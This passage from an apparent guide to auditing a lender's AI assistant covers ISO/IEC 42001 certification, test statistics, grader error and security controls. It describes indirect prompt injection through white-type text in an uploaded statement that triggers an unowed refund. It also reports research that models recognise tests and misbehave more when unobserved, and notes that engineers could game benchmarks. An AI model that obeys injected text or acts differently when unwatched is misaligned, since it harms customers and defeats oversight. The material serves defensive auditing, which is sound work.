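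**The AI system impact assessment** covers only the consequences for people and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she owes nothing, so she misses a payment and damages her credit record. The lender loses almost nothing, so a risk assessment that looked mainly at its own losses would rank the error low. The standard therefore requires the lender to consider the impact assessment when it assesses risks. The standard's guidance suggests recording predictable failures, the groups of people affected and the role of human oversight. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives further guidance.

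The lender must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. An auditor should be suspicious if neither assessment has changed since someone raised the refund limit from 30 to 50 euros.

**Risk treatment** is the choice of what to do about each risk. StackAware, a small company described on the Cloud Security Alliance website, shifted part of its copyright risk to OpenAI by relying on OpenAI's promise to cover certain legal claims. To reduce the risk of leaks, it told staff to opt out of having outside companies train models on its data. Management has to approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk, so the auditor looks for a named manager's approval.

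**The Statement of Applicability** lists the controls the organisation has chosen and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. StackAware applied every control in Annex A, but an organisation can leave a control out if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no outside rule requires it. Part of the lender's statement might look like this:

| Control | Decision and reason | Auditor's response |
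|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Included, to trace refunds | Check that the logs show which model version replied |
| Reporting of concerns | Included, so that staff can report faults | Ask when someone last used it |
| Data preparation | Excluded, because the lender doesn't train the model | Doubtful, because the document reader converts customers' files before the model sees them |
| Suppliers | Excluded, because the model supplier has its own certificate | Reject, because the lender must still control the services it buys |
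| Human review of doubtful refunds | Added by the lender | Test it in stage 2 |

The last row is the lender's own addition, because no control in Annex A requires a person to check an AI system's output. Reviewers with authority to override the system appear only in the guidance, as one example of human oversight. A company could therefore get a certificate without anyone reviewing individual outputs, as long as its risk assessment supported that choice. But the audit criteria include the client's own documented processes, so once the lender's procedure requires a person to review every doubtful refund, the auditors can hold the lender to that requirement.

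### Stage 2: testing the controls

In stage 2 the auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine records. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a note for clients from the certification body LRQA, says this includes functional testing of some controls on representative samples. If the lender's procedure requires a monthly risk meeting, the auditor might ask for the last three sets of minutes, pick one decision and check whether anyone carried it out.

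The standard notes that controls don't always have the intended effect. An auditor should therefore check whether each control would reduce the risk if everyone followed it, and whether it operated throughout the period. For example, a cap of 50 euros per refund has a design fault if customers can claim four refunds in a row, and even a well-designed cap has an operating fault if an engineer switched it off for three days in March. It makes sense to test the design first, because evidence that a control operated is of little use if the control wouldn't reduce the risk.

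### Is the refund review well designed?

The lender's control reads "a person reviews every refund the assistant flags as doubtful". Suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 refunds a month and flags 1,200 of them. The auditor follows one refund from the customer's first message to the payment and checks five things:

- **What triggers a flag.** If the model alone decides, hidden text in a document could persuade it that a refund is routine. A fixed rule, such as flagging every refund that follows an upload, is harder to manipulate.
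- **Whether the money waits.** If the assistant pays first, the review can only discover losses.
- **What the reviewer sees.** The model's one-line summary isn't enough. The reviewer needs the conversation, the uploaded document and the customer's fee history.
- **Whether the reviewer can refuse.** Rejecting a refund shouldn't require a manager's permission.
- **Whether there is enough time.** If one employee has two hours a day for reviews, or about 42 hours a month, each refund gets about two minutes. That may be too little for a long conversation with three attachments.

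The review also can't catch errors the assistant doesn't flag. If 100 of the 10,000 refunds are wrong and the assistant flags 60 of those, even a perfect reviewer would let the other 40 through. These are hard to find among the 8,800 unflagged refunds. A random sample of 200 would contain none of them about 40% of the time. The auditor would do better to concentrate on risky groups, such as repeat refunds, amounts just under 50 euros, and refunds that followed an upload.

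### Did the review operate for six months?

Suppose the auditor chooses January to June 2026. Before sampling, she compares the assistant's log, which shows 7,200 flagged refunds, with the review tool, which shows only 7,050 decisions. The 150 refunds without a decision all date from the Easter weekend, when no reviewer was on duty and the payment software released each refund after 24 hours. A random sample of 60 flagged refunds would have missed all 150 more than a quarter of the time.

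She then samples 60 of the reviewed refunds, making sure that every month, every reviewer and some weekends are represented. For each refund she collects:

- the conversation and any uploaded document
- the time of the flag and the reason for it
- the reviewer's name, and proof that this person had the training and the access rights
- the times at which the reviewer opened the case and decided it
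- the decision and the written reason
- the payment record, to confirm that the money left after the approval and in the approved amount.

The auditor also needs the staff rota and the history of changes to the flagging rule. If an engineer halved the number of flags in May to shorten the queue, the cases still flagged could all look perfect.

If all 60 cases are in order, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the reviews were faulty, because a 5% failure rate would have produced at least one failure in the sample about 95% of the time. But 5% of 7,050 is still about 350 refunds, so she shouldn't report that the control never failed.

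Interviews help her understand the records. She could ask the reviewers:

- "Show me how you would decide this case."
- "When did you last reject a refund, and what happened next?"
- "How many cases does your manager expect you to finish in an hour?"
- "Who does this when you're on holiday?"

The auditor could ask the reviewers' manager who checks their decisions and what approval rate would worry him. The engineers can tell her who is able to change the flagging rule. She should interview the reviewers without their manager in the room, since some of their answers may be about him.

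### Signs of rubber-stamping

Review records can be complete even when the reviewers read nothing. For example, it would be a warning sign if the typical refund review took six seconds and reviewers approved 99.6% of the refunds. Other warning signs are dozens of approvals within a few minutes, the same written reason every time, and long conversations that take no longer to review than short ones.

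This evidence is not conclusive, because a high approval rate is reasonable if the assistant flags too many harmless refunds, and a reviewer may read the case in another window before opening it in the review tool. The auditor therefore has the lending specialist reassess 200 approved refunds using the original conversations.

Suppose the specialist finds that ten of the 200 approvals, or 5%, were wrong. This suggests about 350 wrong approvals over the six months. The reviewers rejected only 28 refunds in that time, so even if every rejection was right, they caught only about 7% of the wrong refunds that reached them. An estimate based on ten cases is rough, but the reviewers would have missed most of the wrong refunds even if the true number of wrong approvals were half as high.

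The auditor could also watch the reviewers for an hour, though people tend to read more carefully when watched. With management's consent, she could instead put 20 clearly wrong refunds from test accounts into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject.

### Nonconformities and their correction

The auditor has to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, together with the evidence. For the Easter weekend she might write:

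> The lender's procedure requires a person to review every flagged refund. From 3 to 6 April 2026, the payment software released 150 flagged refunds without review.

She discusses this with the lender to make sure the evidence is accurate. Under the rules IAS summarises, she may not suggest the cause or the solution.

LRQA grades nonconformities as major or minor. A major one is a missing or failed part of the management system, or a situation that raises significant doubt that the organisation can meet its objectives, its legal duties or the audit criteria. A minor one is a weakness that hasn't yet significantly damaged the system. The Easter gap is probably minor if it happened once and few payments were wrong. Six months of rubber-stamping looks major, because the lender relied on a control that hardly existed.

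The lender must then correct the fault and deal with its consequences, here by reviewing the 150 refunds late. It must also find the cause and look for similar problems elsewhere. If nobody was on duty at Easter, for instance, customers whose accounts the fraud-detection model froze that weekend may have had no one to unfreeze them. Putting a reviewer on the rota for the next holiday would fix one gap, but changing the software so that unreviewed refunds stay blocked would be safer.

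A major nonconformity delays the certificate until the certification body has verified the correction. If the body can't verify it within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough at first, and the auditors check the result at their next visit. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on the certificate.

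### The certificate and the visits that follow

The certificate shows that the lender's management system met the standard within the stated scope, based on the evidence the auditors sampled. The audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling, and LRQA warns clients that an area without findings may still have problems. Under the general rules, a certification audit isn't a legal compliance audit, although the auditors consider whether the system helps the client meet its legal duties.

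A buyer should also check that the certification body is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation requires an outside body to review the certifier's methods and watch it carry out an audit. Sigman describes an organisation that claimed to hold the first certificate before the standard's final draft was out.

The certificate runs for three years. The certification body must make its first surveillance visit within 12 months of the certification decision and visit at least once each calendar year, except when recertification is due. LRQA normally visits every six months. Surveillance visits are shorter than the first audit and, according to Sigman, test only a sample of the Annex A controls.

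If LRQA finds a major nonconformity during surveillance, it normally returns within three months, and this is the first step towards suspending the certificate. A fuller audit, similar to stage 2, must take place before the three years end.

Between visits, the lender has to recognise significant changes itself. The standard doesn't define "significant", so the lender could decide that a new model version isn't significant and skip the new risk assessment. The auditor should ask for the lender's definition and compare it with the past year's changes.

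### A prototype that grades one system

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit judges how an organisation manages AI in general. Kim and colleagues wanted a method for judging a single AI system, including both the way people built it and the results. Their prototype has four parts:

- **A responsibility matrix** shows how far each group is responsible at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities.
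- **An interview protocol** has questions for each group about its part in the work.
- **A maturity matrix** grades each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate grades for process and outcome.
- **A report template** gives recommendations and one of four overall grades. The lowest is for systems that the assessors couldn't examine properly because they lacked access.

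The most useful idea here is to grade process and outcome separately. For example, one topic is whether a system fits into the organisation's existing work. On that topic, the lender could get the top process grade for carefully studying how staff handled refunds before it launched the assistant, but the lowest outcome grade if the old way turned out to work better.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The second was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven people, including three end users. They also presented the method to six experts, mostly from large financial and car companies, and asked for their opinions.

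The interviews revealed real problems. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool largely to show that the business was doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, who responded badly to the tool, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, an end user wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Some knowledge of that system had been lost because three successive teams had worked on it.

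The experts mostly found the method clear and comprehensive, but one found it too general and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three experts suggested changes for companies that use another company's model, as the lender does. Some interviewees without a technical background struggled with the questions. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment.

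This trial is good evidence that structured interviews can reveal problems, but it supports little else. Kim and colleagues didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they hardly tested the half of the method that grades outcomes. They used the first case to develop the maturity matrix, so only the housing tool was a fresh test. Neither system was in regular use at the time, and the experts judged the method from a ten-minute presentation without applying it. The trial also had no comparison with ordinary interviews, which might have found the same problems.

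Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and recommend longer studies that compare teams that use the method with teams that don't. Their funders included NIST and the accounting firm PwC, which has a commercial interest in assurance work. The lender's auditor could still use the interview questions and the separate grades, as long as she adds her own tests of the assistant.

### Can a certified lender run a harmful assistant?

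Critics of management system audits say that a well-documented organisation can run a harmful system. Suppose 20,000 customers a month ask a lender's assistant about late fees, and it wrongly tells one in 500 that they owe nothing. That misleads 40 people a month, some of whom will miss a payment. The lender has measured this error rate, recorded the harm and decided to accept any rate below one in 200, and a senior manager has approved that decision. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no stricter limit, so the lender could keep its certificate.

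So the critics are right, although the standard makes some kinds of neglect harder. An auditor could object if the impact assessment left out the misled customers, or if nobody monitored the assistant's answers. She would have much less to object to if the lender openly accepted the harm, unless the lender's own policy or a law forbade it.

A simple system might stay safe without such processes, so defenders' reply that no system can is too strong if taken literally. A two-person company, for example, might run a simple assistant safely for years without a Statement of Applicability if the payment software limits refunds and the founder reads every complaint.

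But the founder's reading is a process, and the assistant could become unsafe if she stopped. Suppliers replace models, fees change in January and experienced engineers leave. Someone has to notice these changes and have the authority to act on them. This weaker form of the defenders' claim is convincing, but it doesn't show that a company needs this particular standard or a certificate.

There is little evidence on how far good processes reduce harm. The tagging tool's developers skipped an important step and the project failed, which fits the defenders' view, but one case can't show that the missing step caused the failure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a link between process and outcome rather than demonstrate it.

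A partner bank could reasonably treat the lender's certificate as a sign that someone is likely to notice and correct faults in the assistant. If the bank wants to know how many faults there are now, it should ask for the results of tests on the assistant itself.

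## Testing how the system behaves

The auditor can learn from records and interviews whether the lender would notice if its assistant quoted wrong fees. To find out how often the assistant gets fees wrong, she has to test it and count the wrong answers. NIST calls this kind of work TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

Suppose one criterion in the lender's policy is that the assistant makes no false statements about fees. Before testing this, the auditor has to decide what counts as false, which conversations to use, who judges the answers and how many wrong answers are too many. NIST published two drafts in 2026 that help with these decisions.

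### NIST's two drafts on testing

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), numbered AI 200-2, is a method for designing a test around an organisation's own objectives. NIST released the draft on August 7 and took comments until October 6. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages. For the lender they might look like this:

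1. Articulate and organize: the lender states what it wants to learn, such as how often customers hear something false about a fee.
2. Define and construct: the auditor defines a false statement, picks the conversations and builds the test.
3. Apply and measure: she runs the test and records the results.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: she works out which conclusions the results support and what the test left out.

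In the draft's terms, a system goes through "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. For the lender, the Event could be a batch of simulated conversations, the Tool could be a program that compares replies with the fee table, and the Block could be the accuracy of statements about fees.

The framework has no standard list of tests and no pass mark. Marks, a risk consultant, thinks this is a strength. He cites the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. If the lender judged its engineers by the assistant's score on 300 fixed questions, they could paste the answers into the assistant's instructions. The score would then be excellent, but the assistant would be no better at answering customers' other questions.

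The other draft, AI 800-2, is narrower. It covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that software scores. NIST released it on January 30, 2026, and comments closed on March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the draft's practices into three groups: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

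An auditor who uses either draft should check whether NIST has replaced it, possibly under a new number. NIST's November draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801. Other bodies already build on AI 800-2. In July, a network of government institutes whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which adds advice for outside evaluators and refers them to the January draft for detail.

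### From a criterion to a test

The auditor starts by defining failure. Her definition might read:

> A conversation fails if the assistant states a fee, due date or refund that differs from the fee table or the customer's account on that day, and does not correct it before the conversation ends.

She then tries the definition on replies that are hard to classify. "You probably won't be charged" is a failure if the customer does owe a fee, because most people would act on it. "I don't know" isn't false, but an assistant that always said it would get a perfect score, so she counts those replies separately.

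Some failures are also worse than others. A customer who hears 12 euros instead of 15 may be slightly annoyed, while one who hears that she owes nothing may miss a payment. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* accounts for this difference in an example that replaces the vague aim of classifying social media posts "well" with several numerical limits, including that 90% of errors cause only inconvenience. The lender could set one limit for all false statements and a much stricter one for those that could lead to a missed payment.

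The best source of test cases is the assistant's own log. The auditor can grade the assistant's answers in a random sample of last month's conversations, which includes the real mix of questions, spelling mistakes and blurry photographs. But the log covers only the versions in use last month, and it may contain few examples of a rare situation, such as a customer with two loans whose fees changed on the same day. The auditor therefore also writes new conversations and runs them on the current version. She reports the rare cases separately, because mixing 50 of them into a sample of 300 would distort the failure rate.

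Old conversations are hard to replay because a customer's second message responds to the assistant's first reply. If the assistant now replies differently, that second message may no longer make sense. Testing longer conversations therefore requires a person or another language model to play the customer.

**Testing the whole system.** The new conversations should go through the same document reader, fee rules, filter and payment software that customers use. The auditor should check what the assistant did as well as what it wrote, a point that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes about AI agents generally. If the assistant writes "I've refunded your 15 euros", she checks the payment records for the refund. She keeps the full transcripts and notes the model version, the settings and the company serving the model, because the same model can perform differently on another company's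 servers. A trial run of ten conversations will reveal most problems with the setup before she pays for 300.

**Deciding who grades.** A simple program can compare an amount in a reply with the fee table, but it can't reliably judge a statement like "you should be fine until Friday". The lending specialist can, but at two minutes per conversation she would need 100 hours to grade 3,000 conversations. Evaluators therefore often use a second language model as the grader and have people check a sample of its grades.

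**Setting the acceptable rate.** If "no false statement" is taken literally, a single failure breaks the criterion, and no number of correct answers can prove that the assistant meets it. The lender and the auditor need a rate they can test, such as "fewer than 1 in 100 conversations, with 95% confidence". They should write it down before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a manager who learns that 2% of conversations failed may argue for a 3% limit so that the assistant passes.

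### How many conversations to test

If an auditor tests 300 conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For all but very small tests, this bound is about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 conversations.

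| Conversations tested without a failure | 95% upper bound | What that rate would mean in 200,000 conversations a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | Almost 10,000 failures |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 failures |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 failures |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 failures |

The last row gives a reason to doubt claims such as "wrong less than once in 10,000 conversations". A lender that has tested 300 conversations has about a hundredth of the evidence it needs to make that claim.

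With three failures in 300, the best estimate of the failure rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 400 and 5,800 conversations a month. If the agreed limit was 1%, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant is above or below it. She should report that the lender hasn't shown that the assistant meets the limit, which is a weaker finding than that the assistant exceeds it.

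A small test can also fail a good system. If the assistant's true failure rate were 0.5%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 300 conversations without a failure. The lender could agree in advance on a larger test that allows some failures. For a 1% limit, 473 conversations with at most one failure give the same 95% confidence as 300 with none.

The auditor also has to be clear about which conversations the rate describes. The figures above assume that she sampled from all 200,000. If only 20,000 of them mention fees, a sample of 300 contains about 30 that could fail. She could sample 300 fee conversations instead, and three failures would then mean between 40 and 580 a month. That is a tenth of what the same percentage would mean for all 200,000 conversations, so a report that gives the percentage without its base is close to useless. These rates are also averages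 over ordinary customers, so she can learn little from them about a determined attacker or about one group of customers whom the assistant serves badly.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

### Why 30 scenarios run ten times are not 300 trials

Writing 300 realistic scenarios is slow, so testers often write 30 and run each ten times. The replies vary from run to run, and the network of government institutes notes that some variation remains even when a tester sets a model's randomness to zero. But ten runs of the same scenario still have a lot in common. If a scenario depends on how a bank holiday affects a due date, for example, the assistant will probably get most of the ten runs right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it understands the rule.

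Statisticians measure this similarity as a correlation. It is 0 when two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of two different scenarios, and 1 when every run of a scenario gives the same result, so that the other nine runs add no information. With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation of *r*, dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* gives the equivalent number of independent trials. For ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent trials.

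| Scenarios | Runs of each | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate upper bound if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 55 | 5% |
| 60 | 5 | 100 | 3% |
| 150 | 2 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |

Each of the four tests used 300 runs, but a lender that reported the first as "300 tests, no failures" would be claiming a bound about five times too low. The correlation is also uncertain. If no run fails, the results don't vary, so the auditor can't estimate the correlation from them and has to use a figure from earlier tests or assume a cautious one.

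NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which describes a report from February 2026, makes a related distinction between a system's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set is more uncertain because the tester might have picked different questions. Running the 30 scenarios more times mainly improves the estimate of accuracy on those scenarios, but the lender's customers care about accuracy on the wider set.

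NIST analysed results from 22 language models and found that two sets of questions can have the same average score but different patterns of variation. The models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about small tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, their answers were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their scores varied more from one question to the next. Repeated runs would therefore add less information about performance on the table problems than on the logic questions.

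Repeating a test can still be useful because it shows whether a system fails consistently or at random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 leading models in which researchers ran each task five times. Models frequently succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. If the assistant always fails on bank holidays, an engineer can add a rule, but if it fails at random on one question in 50, there may be no particular rule to fix. The lender's auditor could spend most of her budget on different scenarios and repeat only the few whose failure would do the most damage.

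### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Suppose a language model grades 10,000 conversations and flags 3% of them as containing a false statement about fees. Reporting a 3% failure rate would be wrong because the grader makes mistakes. The auditor compares some of its verdicts with the lending specialist's and finds that the grader catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations.

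If the true failure rate is *p*, the flagged rate should be 0.80*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.03 gives *p* = 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. This means about 128 conversations failed. The grader caught 103 of them, missed 25 and flagged another 197 that were fine. About two-thirds of the flags were false alarms, even though the grader correctly passed 98% of the good conversations, because good conversations far outnumbered failed ones.

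The corrected figure depends on the estimates used to calculate it. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good conversations instead of 2%, the true failure rate is about 2.5%. If it wrongly flags 3%, there may have been no failures. An auditor who had checked 500 good conversations and found ten wrongly flagged couldn't rule out either rate. She would need to check a larger sample by hand before she could say whether the assistant meets a 1% limit.

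It would be more useful for the lending specialist to read all 300 flagged conversations, which takes about ten hours at two minutes each. That removes the false alarms. She should also read a random sample of the 9,700 that the grader passed, to see what it missed. With about 25 failures among the 9,700, a sample of 500 would contain none around a quarter of the time, so finding no failures in the sample wouldn't prove that the grader caught them all.

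### Cases unlike real use

The calculations so far assume that the test cases resemble what customers do. If they don't, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error. Suppose the assistant fails in 0.5% of conversations without an uploaded document and 4% of those with one. If uploads make up 2% of the test but 20% of real conversations, the test will show a failure rate of about 0.6% when the real one is 1.2%. The auditor can correct this by weighting each type of conversation by its share of the log.

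The Princeton researchers also found that AI agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently. When they compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy on standard benchmarks rose steadily, while reliability, which they measured as a combination of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. Still, the lender shouldn't assume that a supplier's newer, higher-scoring model will be more reliable with its customers. A simple check is to take 50 questions from the log, write each in four ways, and count how often the answer changes.

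The same caution applies to test results that the supplier sends. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on tests that somebody built. Marks suggests asking what the tester wanted to learn, why they chose those measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test. A supplier's score on general customer-service questions may be accurate but come from a test with no questions about late fees.

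### Questions the model has already seen

A model can score well on a public benchmark because the questions and answers were in its training data, or because it finds them online during the test. *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reports that about 3% of benchmark questions were retrievable from public sources and that performance was 15% lower once this leak was closed. That drop presumably applies to the leaked questions, since 3% of a test can hardly change the total that much. On this evidence, the effect on a whole benchmark may be small, but it could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

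The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that process both images and text. The lender's auditor can do the same by writing her own questions and removing them from any system where the supplier might collect them for training.

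For the lender, outdated training data is probably a bigger risk than leaked answers. The fee table has been on the lender's website for years, so the model may have learned last year's fees in training. The auditor can check this in a test copy by changing the late fee from 15 euros to an unlikely amount, such as 17.30. If the assistant still gives the fee as 15 euros, it isn't using the table.

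The lender's engineers can also spoil a test without cheating. They try the assistant on some questions, improve its instructions, and try again until it does well. If they then report the score on those same questions, it will be too high. The network of government institutes calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes when testers adjust a model's instructions or settings. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets:

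- two to five questions for trying things out
- 70% to 80% of the total for making adjustments
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until the adjustments are finished.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the final set still has to be large enough to give the lender the confidence it wants. If that takes 300 questions and the final set is 30% of the total, the total has to be 1,000. An outside auditor can avoid the need to write that many by bringing 300 questions the engineers have never seen.

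### Graders that share the model's mistakes

Suppose customers have ten working days to pay before the lender charges a fee, but the fee table gives the limit as "ten days". The assistant treats this as calendar days and tells customers they owe a fee several days before they do. If the grader is a similar language model, it may make the same mistake and approve all of these replies.

Correcting for an imperfect grader doesn't necessarily help. If the auditor measured the grader's accuracy by planting obvious errors, such as a fee of 51 euros instead of 15, she might find that it catches 95% of them, but it would still miss every mistake about working days. She has to measure its accuracy on the assistant's real replies, which the lending specialist grades before seeing the grader's verdicts. A grader from a different supplier may make different mistakes, though two models trained on much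 the same text could both miss the errors about working days. Where an exact answer exists, as with the amount of a refund, a program that checks the payment records is better than either grader.

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. The Princeton researchers found errors in the key for τ-bench, a widely used benchmark that simulates customer service. These errors made models look overconfident, because a model that was sure of a correct answer lost points when the key was wrong. On a subset of tasks without known grading errors, almost every model scored better at predicting its own failures.

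Reading transcripts is the best protection against faulty grading, and it can also show which failures are most common. When the Princeton researchers analysed τ-bench transcripts, the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. They used a language model to find the violations, so its findings need checking like any other grader's. Still, the result suggests where the lender's auditor should look first.

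### Models that recognise a test

Some models can recognise a test, and may then behave better than they would with a customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an attempt to measure this effect by suppressing the patterns inside the model that represent being evaluated. Some misbehaviour then increased modestly, particularly going along with harmful instructions and attempts at misuse, but most other results changed little.

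This is useful evidence because the researchers changed the model's awareness directly instead of guessing at it from its replies. However, it comes from one model, and only a company with access to the model's internals can run such an experiment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Testers can search transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The network of government institutes describes measuring this silent recognition as an unsolved problem.

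For the lender, the danger is probably greater in some tests than in others. A model that detects signs of a test might refuse a dishonest refund request that it would otherwise grant. Detecting those signs would less clearly help it read a fee table, although it might read more carefully.

The auditor can make her tests harder to recognise. Test customers shouldn't have names like "Test User 7", round account balances or perfect spelling, or send all their questions at three in the morning. Some should wander off the subject or give up halfway, as real customers do.

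She also has an advantage over anyone who tests a model before release, because the assistant has already talked to real customers. She can take 300 fee conversations from the log, with the same assistant version and a similar mix of questions, and grade them exactly as she graded her 300 test conversations. If three of the test conversations fail and 12 of the real ones do, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. The model might have recognised the test, or her cases might have been too easy. She may never find out which, but she should estimate the failure rate from the real conversations and use the tests to look for faults that don't appear in the log.

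## What AI changes in a security audit

The fee tests covered ordinary customers. An attacker instead looks for one conversation in which the assistant does something it shouldn't, and repeats it. Security auditors have checked companies' defences against attackers for decades, so the lender's auditor can start with the security audit they already know and work out what the assistant adds to it.

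### What a conventional audit examines

Companies usually take their security criteria from ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 or NIST SP 800-53. ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard for information security management systems. It works much like ISO/IEC 42001, and its 2022 edition lists 93 controls. A SOC 2 report, issued by an accounting firm, covers a company's controls either on a single date (Type 1) or over several months (Type 2). NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand controls written for US federal agencies. It has ready-made selections of controls, called baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

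An auditor would ask the lender much the same questions under any of the three. Do staff need a second proof of identity to log in? Do employees who leave lose their access the same day? Does the lender encrypt customers' documents, install security updates, test its backups and read its alerts?

All of this still applies to the assistant. An attacker with an engineer's password doesn't need to trick the model, because the password is enough to rewrite the standing instructions, raise the refund cap or copy the folder of payslips. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page about adapting SP 800-53 to AI, describes the security of AI systems as "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure they run on. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) assume in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that an organisation already has a security programme. A lender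 that has never had a conventional security audit should get one before it pays anyone to attack the model.

### The same controls with new questions

For each familiar control, the auditor keeps the usual question and adds another:

| Control | Added question | Added evidence | Added test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Does the register include the model's weights, the standing instructions, and the training and retrieval data? | Entries with an owner, a version and a storage place | Trace one reply back to everything that shaped it |
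| Access rights | What can the assistant itself read and do? | The permissions of the account it runs under | Use that account to request another customer's file |
| Input checking | What can text in a customer's file cause? | A map of text sources and the tools within their reach | Upload a harmless instruction and see whether the assistant follows it |
| Change management | Who notices when the supplier alters the model? | Supplier notices and version numbers in the log | Match each new version with a retest |
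| Supply chain | What does the supplier's own audit leave out? | The scope of its report, and the contract | Check that the lender operates the controls the supplier leaves to it |
| Logging | Can the lender reconstruct why the assistant acted? | The text the model received, its version and its tool requests | Explain one refund from the logs alone |
| Vulnerability repair | If no patch exists, what contains the damage? | A list of open weaknesses, each with an owner and a limit | Assume the attack works and test the limit |
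| Penetration testing | How often does an attack succeed? | Transcripts with the number of attempts | Repeat and vary each attack |
| Incident response | Can staff stop the refunds without closing the chat? | The response plan and records of drills | Time a drill at night |

### A refund that passes every usual check

Suppose the bank statement with the instruction in white type leads the assistant to refund a 15-euro fee that the lender had charged correctly. A conventional auditor who reviewed the event would find the following:

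- **Login.** The customer entered the right password and a code from her phone.
- **Encryption.** The lender encrypted the file during the upload and in storage.
- **Virus scan.** The scanner found nothing, because a sentence in white type isn't a virus.
- **Access review.** Only the document reader and two engineers can open the folder, and a manager confirmed this last quarter.
- **Payment authorisation.** The request came from the assistant's account, which has permission to refund up to 50 euros.

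All five controls worked as the lender designed them, but the combined system had a fault. Text from an untrusted file reached a model that can trigger payments, and no other part of the system checked whether the customer was owed the money.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save his output, and the compiler overwrote it.

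The problem is old, but one of the usual fixes isn't available for language models. Attackers have long typed database commands into web forms in the hope that the database would run them. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI. Developers can mark uploaded text as data and train models to give it less authority, which makes attacks fail more often but doesn't rule them out.

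An honest customer could upload a bank statement that contains an attacker's instructions. Statements include payment descriptions, and anyone who sends the customer two cents can write one. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and note that the victim is often the user. The login would identify the customer to the lender rather than the attacker who wrote the instructions.

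### An attack on a live banking assistant

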